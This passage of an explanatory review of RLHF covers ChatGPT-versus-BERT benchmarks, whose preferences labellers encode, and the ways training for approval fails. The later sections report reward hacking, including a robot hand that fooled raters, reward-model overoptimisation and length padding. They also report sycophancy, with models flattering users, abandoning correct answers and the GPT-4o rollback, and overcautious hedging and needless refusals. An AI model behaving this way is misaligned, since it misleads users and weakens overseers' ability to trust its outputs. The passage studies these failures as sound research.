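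The full RTE set gives the most reliable estimate of how much the reasoning helped. Five plain examples raised the score by 0.6 points, and adding the reasoning raised it by another 5.5. This second gain is larger than Sprague and colleagues' later results would suggest for most language tasks, but RTE tests inference, and they found gains on logic.

### What the comparison can attribute

The prompt experiment changes one thing at a time, so it measures the effect of chain-of-thought prompting on ChatGPT. The comparison with BERT can't isolate the effect of chain of thought or RLHF, because ChatGPT differs from the fine-tuned models in size, training text, reading direction and human feedback, and it wasn't fine-tuned on GLUE's labelled examples for the test. Its training text may also have included some of the test items, since GLUE is public.

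Measuring the effect of RLHF would require testing ChatGPT's own base model, or a version with only supervised fine-tuning, on the same items. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the base model of the GPT-3.5 series often scored higher than its tuned successors on tasks with short, fixed answers. RLHF therefore probably doesn't explain ChatGPT's better GLUE scores.

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) isolated the difference between the BERT and GPT styles by training pairs of models, with between 17 million and 1 billion weights, on the same data. The two models in each pair differed only in reading direction and training exercise. After fine-tuning on MNLI, a BERT-style model with 150 million weights scored 89.2%, and a GPT-style model with 400 million scored 88.2%. The GPT-style models did better on tasks such as answering general-knowledge questions. Training a finished model further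 on the other style's exercise didn't close the gap.

A study published at about the same time found that models did better if they learned to predict the next token first and to fill in blanks afterwards. Weller and colleagues attribute this result to the study's smaller amount of training, 100 billion tokens compared with up to 2 trillion in their own. If Weller and colleagues' results also hold for much larger models, ChatGPT's design put it at a disadvantage on GLUE, but its size and training data more than made up for this on some tasks.

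The averages also don't reflect that ChatGPT is more general. BERT-base's 79.2 comes from a separate fine-tuned copy for each task, while ChatGPT's 78.7 comes from one model given a description of each task in words. A user with no labelled examples can't get BERT-base's score. ChatGPT's result was a big advance for that user, though a company with a large labelled dataset and one fixed task would have been better off with RoBERTa.

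### Broader tests in 2023

In *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT without examples on 20 datasets and concluded that specialised models usually beat it. Their summary is slightly misleading, because the "fine-tuning" scores for the 13 reasoning datasets come from other large models given few-shot prompts. ChatGPT lost to a fine-tuned model on each of the other seven datasets.

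ChatGPT trailed the best fine-tuned model most at finding names in news stories. Its F1 score, which combines the share of marked names that were correct with the share of real names it found, was 53.2, against 94.6 for that model. On questions about how a dialogue should continue, ChatGPT scored 76.2%, above fine-tuned BERT (65.7%) and RoBERTa (69.5%) but below a model designed for dialogue (93.5%).

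Qin and colleagues also found that ChatGPT tended to answer "yes". On RTE, it was right on 92.5% of the pairs where the second sentence followed from the first and 78.6% of the others. Text-davinci-003 had the opposite tendency, scoring 70.6% and 90.8%. Qin and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have caused ChatGPT's tendency, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that a lack of feedback on paraphrases may explain its MRPC score, but neither group tested its explanation. OpenAI also used RLHF, with PPO, to train text-davinci-003, so RLHF alone can't explain why the two models differ in this way, though different feedback data might.

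Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT*, ran a larger test, sending more than 38,000 prompts through as many as 20 accounts. ChatGPT did worse than the best specialised model on all 25 of their tasks, averaging 56.5 against 73.7. They express the shortfall as a share of the specialised model's score:

loss = (best model's score − ChatGPT's score) / best model's score

The loss averaged 52.6% on eight tasks about emotions and 12.8% on the other 17. Five of the eight use the same collection of Reddit comments, so that dataset weighs heavily in the overall average. In the basic version of the task, the model chooses from 28 labels for a comment's emotions, and ChatGPT scored 25.6 against 52.8. People often disagree about emotions, so a model trained on the labellers' earlier choices has a large advantage. Rewording the prompt raised ChatGPT's score on the sentiment of Polish reviews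 by up to 14.8 points. GPT-4 came within 1% to 6% of the best model on two inference tasks but was still about 50% behind on two emotion tasks.

A few months later, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued in *Pushing the Limits of ChatGPT on NLP Tasks* that ChatGPT fell short partly because a full training set doesn't fit in a prompt, and partly because tasks such as marking names in a text are awkward to recast as text generation. Using techniques to work around these problems, they got ChatGPT to match or outperform fine-tuned models on many of the tasks they selected.

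### Where BERT-style models are still preferred

BERT-style models have also improved. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, which takes in 8,192 tokens at a time, 16 times as many as BERT, and uses design improvements from GPT-style models. Park, Lee and Kang's *UltraBERT* (October 2026) reported a GLUE score of 91.0 for its model, compared with 90.4 and 85.2 for the larger versions of ModernBERT and BERT. All three models have fewer than 400 million weights.

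*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares three older, fine-tuned BERT-style models with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were prompted with or without examples. The table shows the best F1 score in each group, averaged over the labels, and the range of costs for classifying a million texts at January 2026 prices.

| Task | BERT-style, F1 | Prompted, F1 | BERT-style, cost | Prompted, cost |
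|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews, 2 labels | 94.8 | 96.5 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| Short film comments, 2 labels | 94.4 | 94.4 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| News topics, 4 labels | 94.6 | 91.4 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| Encyclopaedia entries, 14 labels | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

The BERT-style models were usually faster too, though GPT-4o beat BERT and RoBERTa on the long reviews. The BERT-style models had between 25,000 and 560,000 labelled training examples, and the costs don't include labelling or fine-tuning. At these prices, Claude could sort 1,000 short comments for about 33 cents, so it would make no sense to label thousands of examples for a job that small. For a company that sorts millions of messages a day, the extra cost of prompting soon becomes large. Valdes Gonzalez also points out that a company can run a BERT-style model on its own computers, which keeps the data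 private and prevents an outside provider from changing the model. Such a model always returns one of the allowed labels, whereas a GPT-style model can write something else, as *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) notes. ChatGPT sometimes did this in 2023, answering "neutral" or "mixed" when told to choose between "positive" and "negative".

Other comparisons are less favourable to BERT-style models. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (2025), which covers 22 datasets, recommends large language models to anyone who needs the best accuracy and can afford them, and RoBERTa-type models as a near-optimal compromise. *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that BERT-style models often did better on six difficult datasets, but that large language models did better on tasks requiring world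 knowledge or deeper understanding.

Labelled examples account for much of the difference between the two kinds of model. *BTZSC* (2026) tested classification without labelled examples. The smallest BERT-style models did about as badly as GPT-style models with a billion weights or fewer. A GPT-style model with 12 billion weights reached an F1 of 0.67. The best model, an 8-billion-weight model specialised in scoring how well two texts match, scored about 5 points higher.

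The other main use of BERT-style models is search. A program turns every document into a vector in advance, then finds the vectors closest to the query's vector. Many chatbots use this method to find passages to answer from, so a GPT-style model's answer may depend on passages found by a BERT-style model. On BEIR, a collection of search tests, the larger BERT scored 38.6, ModernBERT 45.2 and UltraBERT 47.7. When Weller and colleagues wrote in 2025, however, models adapted from GPT-style models, with 7 billion or more weights, led the main public ranking. Weller and colleagues expected a BERT-style model with 3 billion weights to do better, but nobody had built one to test this. Park and colleagues' results give a reason for caution about scaling up, because their BERT-style models stopped improving on practical tasks after 1 to 2 trillion tokens of training, while a GPT-style model with 1.7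 billion weights kept improving.

### Models that combine the two styles

The top models in the search ranking show that the two styles are not strictly separate. *NeoMME* (2026) describes several ways to convert a GPT-style model, such as letting it read in both directions and then training it further to fill in blanks.

RLHF itself depends on a mix of the two approaches. InstructGPT's reward model used a GPT-style network for a BERT-style task, producing a score instead of text. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes this design as standard.

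BERT-style models can also judge which of two answers is better. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, gave ModernBERT a request, two answers and a sentence with a blank to fill with the number of the better answer. Separate versions with 400 million weights, each trained for one subject, picked the better answer 91.2% of the time on reasoning and 89.3% on safety. A conventional reward model with 70 billion weights scored 90.6% and 92.8%. On ordinary chat, the small model did much worse, scoring 78.8% against 89.7%. The comparison also favours the small models, because they were given both answers together, while the standard test has a reward model score each answer separately. PPO needs a score for a single answer, so a model that only picks the better of two couldn't replace InstructGPT's reward model without further changes.

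## Whose preferences the training aligned the model to

Calling a model "aligned" means little without saying whom it is aligned with. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT's training aligned GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. They did not claim that these were the right people to ask. They aimed to show that the method could align a model with one particular group for one particular use.

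Many later descriptions leave out these limits. *A Survey of Large Language Models* introduces RLHF as a way "to align LLMs with human values", and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) connects it with goals "more closely aligned with human values". *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites the InstructGPT paper for assistants "aligned with broad human values", a claim Ouyang and colleagues had declined to make. Zhou and colleagues and a freeCodeCamp tutorial refer to human intent instead. In its own blog post on InstructGPT, OpenAI warned that the training didn't guarantee alignment with any broader group, but ended by saying that it improved alignment "with human intentions".

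Ouyang and colleagues defined alignment as acting on the user's intentions, so "intent" is easier to defend than "values" as a description of what the model was aligned to. But the labellers hadn't written the customers' prompts and couldn't ask what the customers meant, so the model learned from the labellers' guesses about the customers' intentions.

### Who influenced the data

OpenAI chose its labellers partly because they agreed with its researchers, so the team leaned towards the researchers' judgement before the labelling began. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own flags and rankings. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The cut-offs were roughly 75% agreement and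 a mark of 6.

Ouyang and colleagues describe the labellers as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Nineteen of the roughly 40 answered a voluntary survey. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, none was 65 or over, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest came from seven other countries.

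The researchers shaped the data again by writing the labelling instructions and answering questions in a shared chat room. One instruction was to reward expressions of uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

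Customers influenced the training through the prompts they sent. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, so the early customers came disproportionately from the company's networks. A customer's interests can also differ from those of the people who use its product. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps people on its site as long as possible. OpenAI also lists the preferences implicit in its API policies as an influence, presumably because rules about what customers may build affect which requests they send.

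OpenAI has not published comparable information about ChatGPT's trainers or their instructions.

### What OpenAI told labellers to put first

OpenAI had labellers prioritise helpfulness in training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because those two were, in the researchers' words, "what we really care about".

The evaluation instructions explain how to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. A helpful answer follows the user's intention, even if the user phrased the question badly. A truthful one corrects false premises, so if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should reply that she didn't. A harmless one avoids physical, psychological or social harm. Labellers could still prefer a slightly less truthful or harmless answer if it was much more helpful and the matter was not high-stakes, as medical advice would be. In borderline cases,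 they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

Ouyang and colleagues did not train InstructGPT to put safety first because whether a text is harmful depends on its use. For example, someone might want offensive sentences to train a filter that detects them. The researchers were also concerned that a model that learns to refuse might turn down innocent requests. They left the problem to later work, so InstructGPT would give advice on shoplifting.

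The reversal also shows how much a "stated preference" depends on the question asked. The same labeller, comparing the same two answers, could properly choose one during training and the other during evaluation.

### Whether other labellers agreed

To check whether the model had merely learned the tastes of its own labellers, Ouyang and colleagues hired more people from the same two suppliers, without the screening test, and used none of their work for training. These new labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. They also agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original labellers.

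The researchers also tested the reward model by dividing the original labellers into five groups, training a reward model on four and testing it on the fifth, and repeating this so that each group was left out once. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers excluded from their training, compared with 72.4% for labellers included in it. A drop of less than three points means that most of what the models learned was common to the whole team.

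Both results are good evidence against a narrow kind of overfitting. They are much weaker evidence about the wider public's preferences, because the new labellers came through the same suppliers and worked for the same company. The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy to agree on, since almost anyone who asks for a story would prefer a story to a list of further story assignments. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on requests where people disagree about what the model should do.

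### What one reward model does with a 60–40 split

Suppose someone asks whether the moon landing was worth the money. Answer A sets out the arguments on both sides, while answer B says yes and gives reasons. Among the raters, 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B. The reward model's loss is lowest when its predicted probability matches the 60%, so it learns the gap

r(A) − r(B) = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

The gap would be the same if all the raters preferred A but many clicked carelessly. The formula has one score for each answer, so it can't distinguish mistakes from real differences of opinion.

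Now suppose that the starting model is equally likely to write either answer. According to the formula for the best policy, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.405/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty:

| β | Odds of A over B | How often the best policy writes A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.02 (InstructGPT's setting) | 640 million to 1 | Practically always |

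Real training stops well short of the last row, but it moves the model in that direction. When a modest majority of raters prefers one kind of answer, the model can learn to give it almost every time, and the 40% who preferred another kind then almost never get it.

InstructGPT's data also hid such splits, because OpenAI saved money by having only one labeller judge most comparisons. A single vote for A looks the same whether 60% or 99% of people would have cast it. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), other developers collect several votes and then record only the majority's choice. The reward model is then trained only on the fact that A won, and it can keep reducing its loss by widening the gap between A's score and B's. The data usually omit how strongly people feel, too. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that most methods designed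 for diverse preferences still assume that everyone holds them equally strongly.

With three answers, the majority can even lose. Let answer C be a bare "yes" with no reasons. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40%, who want a direct reply, rank them B, C, A. These are the chances that each answer beats a rival picked at random:

- A: (60% + 60%) / 2 = 60%
- B: (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70%
- C: (40% + 0%) / 2 = 20%

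Halpern, Micha and colleagues show that a reward model ranks answers by exactly this chance if it has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. B, which nobody ranks last, wins under this rule even though 60% of raters prefer A to B. Without C in the set, A would have come first. The winner can therefore depend on which other answers the model happened to generate, even when no rater's opinion changes.

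### Whose opinions the tuned models matched

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared language models with the American public. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center and put them to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. For each question, they read off the probability that a model gave to each option and compared these with the shares of people who had chosen it:

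similarity = average over questions of [ 1 − W / (N − 1) ]

N is the number of options, and W measures how far one set of answers must shift along the scale to match the other. If everyone chooses the first of four options and the model always chooses the second, W is 1 and the similarity is 0.67. If the model always chooses the fourth, W is 3 and the similarity is 0. These are some of the scores for OpenAI's models:

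| Group | davinci (GPT-3) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

GPT-3 was about equally close to liberals and to very conservative people, and closer to poorer people than to richer ones. Text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals than to very conservative people, and closer to richer people than to poorer ones. Santurkar and colleagues describe this as a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people, but the table shows that the tuned models also moved away from every group in it. Text-davinci-003 moved away from liberals less than from any other group.

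The reason is that text-davinci-003 usually gave more than 99% of its probability to one option. It did so for approval of Joe Biden, for example, while real Democrats are divided on many questions. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers matched the most common view among liberals and moderates but left out the disagreement within those groups, as one would expect from the 60–40 example. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group helped only modestly, and the gaps between groups remained.

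Reinforcement learning can't be the only cause of the political shift, because the shift had already begun in text-davinci-001, which OpenAI tuned with the supervised method FeedME. Tuning also doesn't always cause the shift, since AI21's tuned model stayed close to the untuned ones. The groups that OpenAI's models matched best resemble InstructGPT's labellers in some ways, such as education, and people over 65 were poorly represented among the labellers and in the models' answers. But Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models. Their test also covers only American opinion, and a model may express different views in conversation than in a multiple-choice survey.

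They don't treat a perfect match with public opinion as the goal, because that would include the public's prejudices. Ouyang and colleagues had similarly suggested that when a text particularly affects a minority, that minority's preferences might deserve more weight than the average labeller's. They also thought it impossible to align one model with everyone's preferences at once.

### Keeping the disagreement

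Researchers have since looked for ways to train on disagreement without averaging it away. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models instead of one, aiming for the share of models that prefer an answer to match the share of people who do. In the moon landing example, six of ten reward models would favour A and four would favour B, and each would produce its own policy. The researchers prove that a small set of reward models can represent a diverse population accurately, and their method doesn't require data on who gave which rating or which group each rater belongs to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes another approach, which gives each answer a range of scores so that a divisive answer can be told apart from a mediocre one.

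These methods preserve the split, but a developer still has to decide what to do with it. The chatbot could show every user both views, give each user the kind of answer they prefer, or write A 60% of the time. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that anyone who claims to have aligned a model with plural preferences must also state "whose preferences define success". Building a better reward model can't answer that question or make up for people the developer never asked.

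### What general preferences leave out

Even where raters agree, their choices may not cover everything that people want from a model. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four open models with up to 7 billion weights on about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, which concern helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested each model before training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after either PPO or DPO:

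| Quality | What they measured | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | How often the model failed to call a wrong action wrong | Better: from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO |
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations of a sentence | No clear change |
| Stereotypes | How often the model agreed with a stereotype | Worse: from below 40% to above 80% |
| Truthfulness | Multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA | Worse: down 25% on average |
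| Privacy | How often the model revealed details it had been told to keep private | Worse: up 12% on average |

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the increase in stereotyping and most of the decline in truthfulness, while PPO and DPO caused most of the privacy leaks. Li and colleagues suggest that examples of helpfulness taught the models to agree with users (sycophancy).

That explanation would also cast doubt on the one clear improvement, which was on the ethics test. Every action in that test was wrong, and the model passed by answering yes when asked whether the action was against human morality. A model that had simply become more likely to say yes would do better on ethics and worse on stereotypes, which matches the results.

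The results can't be applied to ChatGPT, because they come from small models trained on another company's data. InstructGPT, for its part, became somewhat more truthful in OpenAI's tests. But the results do show that a model can learn a set of general preferences and still get worse at things most people would say they value.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that better data would not solve the underlying problem, because preferences are the wrong target. In their view, people work out their preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are a poor substitute for what matters to them. A single reward score also assumes that people can rank any two options. In hard choices they often can't, and a good adviser would help them think without pretending to know which option is best.

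Preferences also change, and an assistant that someone uses for years could satisfy that person's preferences by gradually altering them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) develops this objection, arguing that people partly form their preferences while using a system. Measuring how well a system satisfies preferences then can't show whether it respects its users or has shaped what they want. Some preferences are also a bad guide. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a model trained on their choices won't learn to avoid it.

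Preferences can still be defended as a workable proxy. OpenAI used them because the problems it wanted to solve are "complex and subjective" and simple automatic measures don't fully capture them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues add that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it. Training on labellers' choices also made GPT-3 more useful.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They think a reward score is reasonable for limited tasks, such as planning a trip or helping with maths homework, where people can usually weigh one consideration against another. They also argue that RLHF doesn't really aim at preferences. Labellers judge how well an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful or truthful, rather than how much they would personally enjoy it, and the model learns that standard from their choices.

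OpenAI's instructions support this reading, since reordering the standards changed which answer a labeller should choose. The proxy therefore seems defensible for single answers like InstructGPT's. It is much weaker for an assistant that advises one person on many matters over several years, because one-off comparisons contain little information about how that person's life goes.

### From rankings to written principles

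If labellers' choices are evidence about a standard, developers can also write the standard down and train on it more directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant, which would admit when it is unsure what someone wants, leave hard decisions to the user, avoid manipulation, and refuse to harm others. They see Anthropic's Constitutional AI as a step in this direction. Its developers write a short list of principles, the constitution. The model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers, and is trained first on the revisions and then with AI feedback based on the same principles. OpenAI published its own, longer document, the Model Spec, in 2024.

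A written standard has a practical advantage over a set of rankings because outsiders can read it and object to it. InstructGPT's users could learn that training put helpfulness first only by reading a research paper. Developers can also change a principle and have a model judge the answers again, without hiring people to redo the comparisons.

But the difference is smaller than it may seem. InstructGPT's labelling instructions were already a kind of specification, with definitions, an order of priority and exceptions. A constitution still needs an interpreter, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even strong models of the time struggled to match human judgement on subtle moral questions. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out that a constitution also combines people's preferences, this time about principles, and that someone must decide what to do when the principles conflict. Zhi-Xuan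 and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate its standards, and they expect those standards to differ between systems.

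## Where training for approval goes wrong

In its launch post, OpenAI listed several faults in ChatGPT and explained some of them. ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, and OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix:

- Reinforcement learning had no "source of truth". Nothing in the process checked whether the answers that trainers preferred were correct.
- Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.
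- In supervised fine-tuning, the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but the example answers reflected what the human trainer knew.

ChatGPT was also long-winded and overused certain phrases. OpenAI blamed its trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, along with over-optimisation of the reward model. ChatGPT might also claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer it correctly after a slight rephrasing.

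Many of these faults arise because people want answers that are correct and useful but can only reward answers that look correct and useful to them. RLHF then trains the policy on a model's prediction of those judgements. The policy may learn to write answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike, which people can at least notice and reject. It may also learn to write answers that people like but that are wrong. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives an example from robotics. Raters who saw only flat images were supposed to teach a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because this looked like grasping in the images.

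### Higher scores and worse answers

Goodhart's law says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how this happens with reward models. Having people judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model instead and treated its "gold" score as the true quality of an answer. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90% of those choices. Finally, they trained a policy with 1.2 billion weights to maximize the scores from these new reward models, without a KL penalty.

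The score from the imitation kept climbing during training, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from. The constants α and β are fitted to the data, so this β is not the strength of the KL penalty. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, reinforcement learning raises the gold score from 0 to a peak of 1.36 at d = 2.7. The score returns to 0 at d = 7.4 and falls to −1.5 at d = 10. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results with 60,000.

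Random errors in the reward model explain part of the gap between the two scores. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, and both follow a normal distribution, only half of any gain in the score reflects better quality. But these errors would only slow the improvement. To explain the fall, Gao and colleagues point to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers might always have been better in its training data, so it would keep rewarding length even after extra length stopped helping.

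A larger reward model made β smaller, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found a formula for how the amount of data affects the results. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from the training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance.

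In these experiments, adding a KL penalty had no advantage over stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Both methods can keep the gold score from falling, but they don't make the reward model more accurate.

Collecting new comparisons before each new round of training, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, addresses the problem more directly. If α and β stay the same in every round, splitting the training into k rounds should raise the final gold score by β · d · log k. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction from their formula but did not test it.

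Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's choices between answers used in place of the gold score.

### Longer answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of RLHF's benefit comes from longer answers. The researchers trained LLaMA models with 7 billion weights on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on answers to technical questions, and RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both the better and the worse reply.

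| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Wins against SFT: PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against SFT: PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins against SFT: the longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

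Singhal and colleagues calculated the third row by grouping answers of similar length and comparing rewards within each group. On WebGPT, the gain in reward almost disappeared. Length explained less of the gain on Stack, probably because the answers there were already close to the maximum length before PPO.

The last three rows are harder to interpret, because the judges were OpenAI models rather than people, and these models may themselves favour long answers. But a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length worked about as well as a reward model trained on preferences. Choosing the longest of eight answers worked much less well on WebGPT and RLCD, so the length reward must have changed more than the length of the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty stopped the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so that adding detail became the easiest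 way to lengthen them. Without the penalty, the length reward won only 53% of comparisons on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT's pairs, 59.6% of Stack's and 63.1% of RLCD's. The reward models exaggerated this tendency, and on WebGPT the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.72. The models learned very little from most pairs, and the pairs they learned easily tended to be ones where the longer answer was preferred. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a more general version of this weakness, in which current methods often learn what correlates with people's feedback instead of what causes it.

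Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to control length, and none worked on all three datasets. Strengthening the KL penalty, subtracting points for length and leaving long answers out of training usually made answers shorter than ordinary PPO did. But the answers were still longer than before PPO, the judges usually liked them less, and in some cases the reward did not rise.

Removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often gave the best single result. On Stack, answers shrank to 148 tokens, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, a reward model trained on balanced data predicted only 52.6% of choices, barely better than guessing, and on RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation with length. The 2024 study of DPO-like methods also found that length correction didn't help with over-optimisation in general and might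 even make it worse.

### Agreeing with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all of them adjusted their answers to suit the user. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a user's hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with LLaMA 2 the most affected and GPT-4 the least.

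Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters had encouraged this, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A simple statistical model used these features to predict which answer people had preferred and was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion weights. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. The bias toward agreement is therefore small, but training can turn a small preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model, as the example of raters who split 60–40 illustrated.

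They also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred corrections that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time. The test was severe because each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging conversations in which someone else held the false belief, so the agreeing replies they chose had persuaded rather than flattered them.

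Reinforcement learning isn't the only source of sycophancy. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, while every version with further training sometimes did, including those with only supervised fine-tuning, so preference training can't be the sole cause. When the user named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models abandoned answers they held firmly as often as those they held loosely.

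On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Four days later, it had to begin withdrawing the update because of sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that separated their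 effects.

The tests before launch missed the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and so did a small user trial. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update because the trial users liked it. Their approval was weak evidence, since it had the same bias as the ratings used in training. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over problems with behaviour, even when users' ratings are good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

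Users can give high ratings to answers that harm them. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who got advice on a personal conflict from a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again than people who talked to a less sycophantic model. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain why its users were less willing to repair the relationship.

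Rates of sycophancy from different studies are hard to compare. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found that researchers measure it in five main ways, and criticised them for not testing whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

### Persuading people that wrong answers are right

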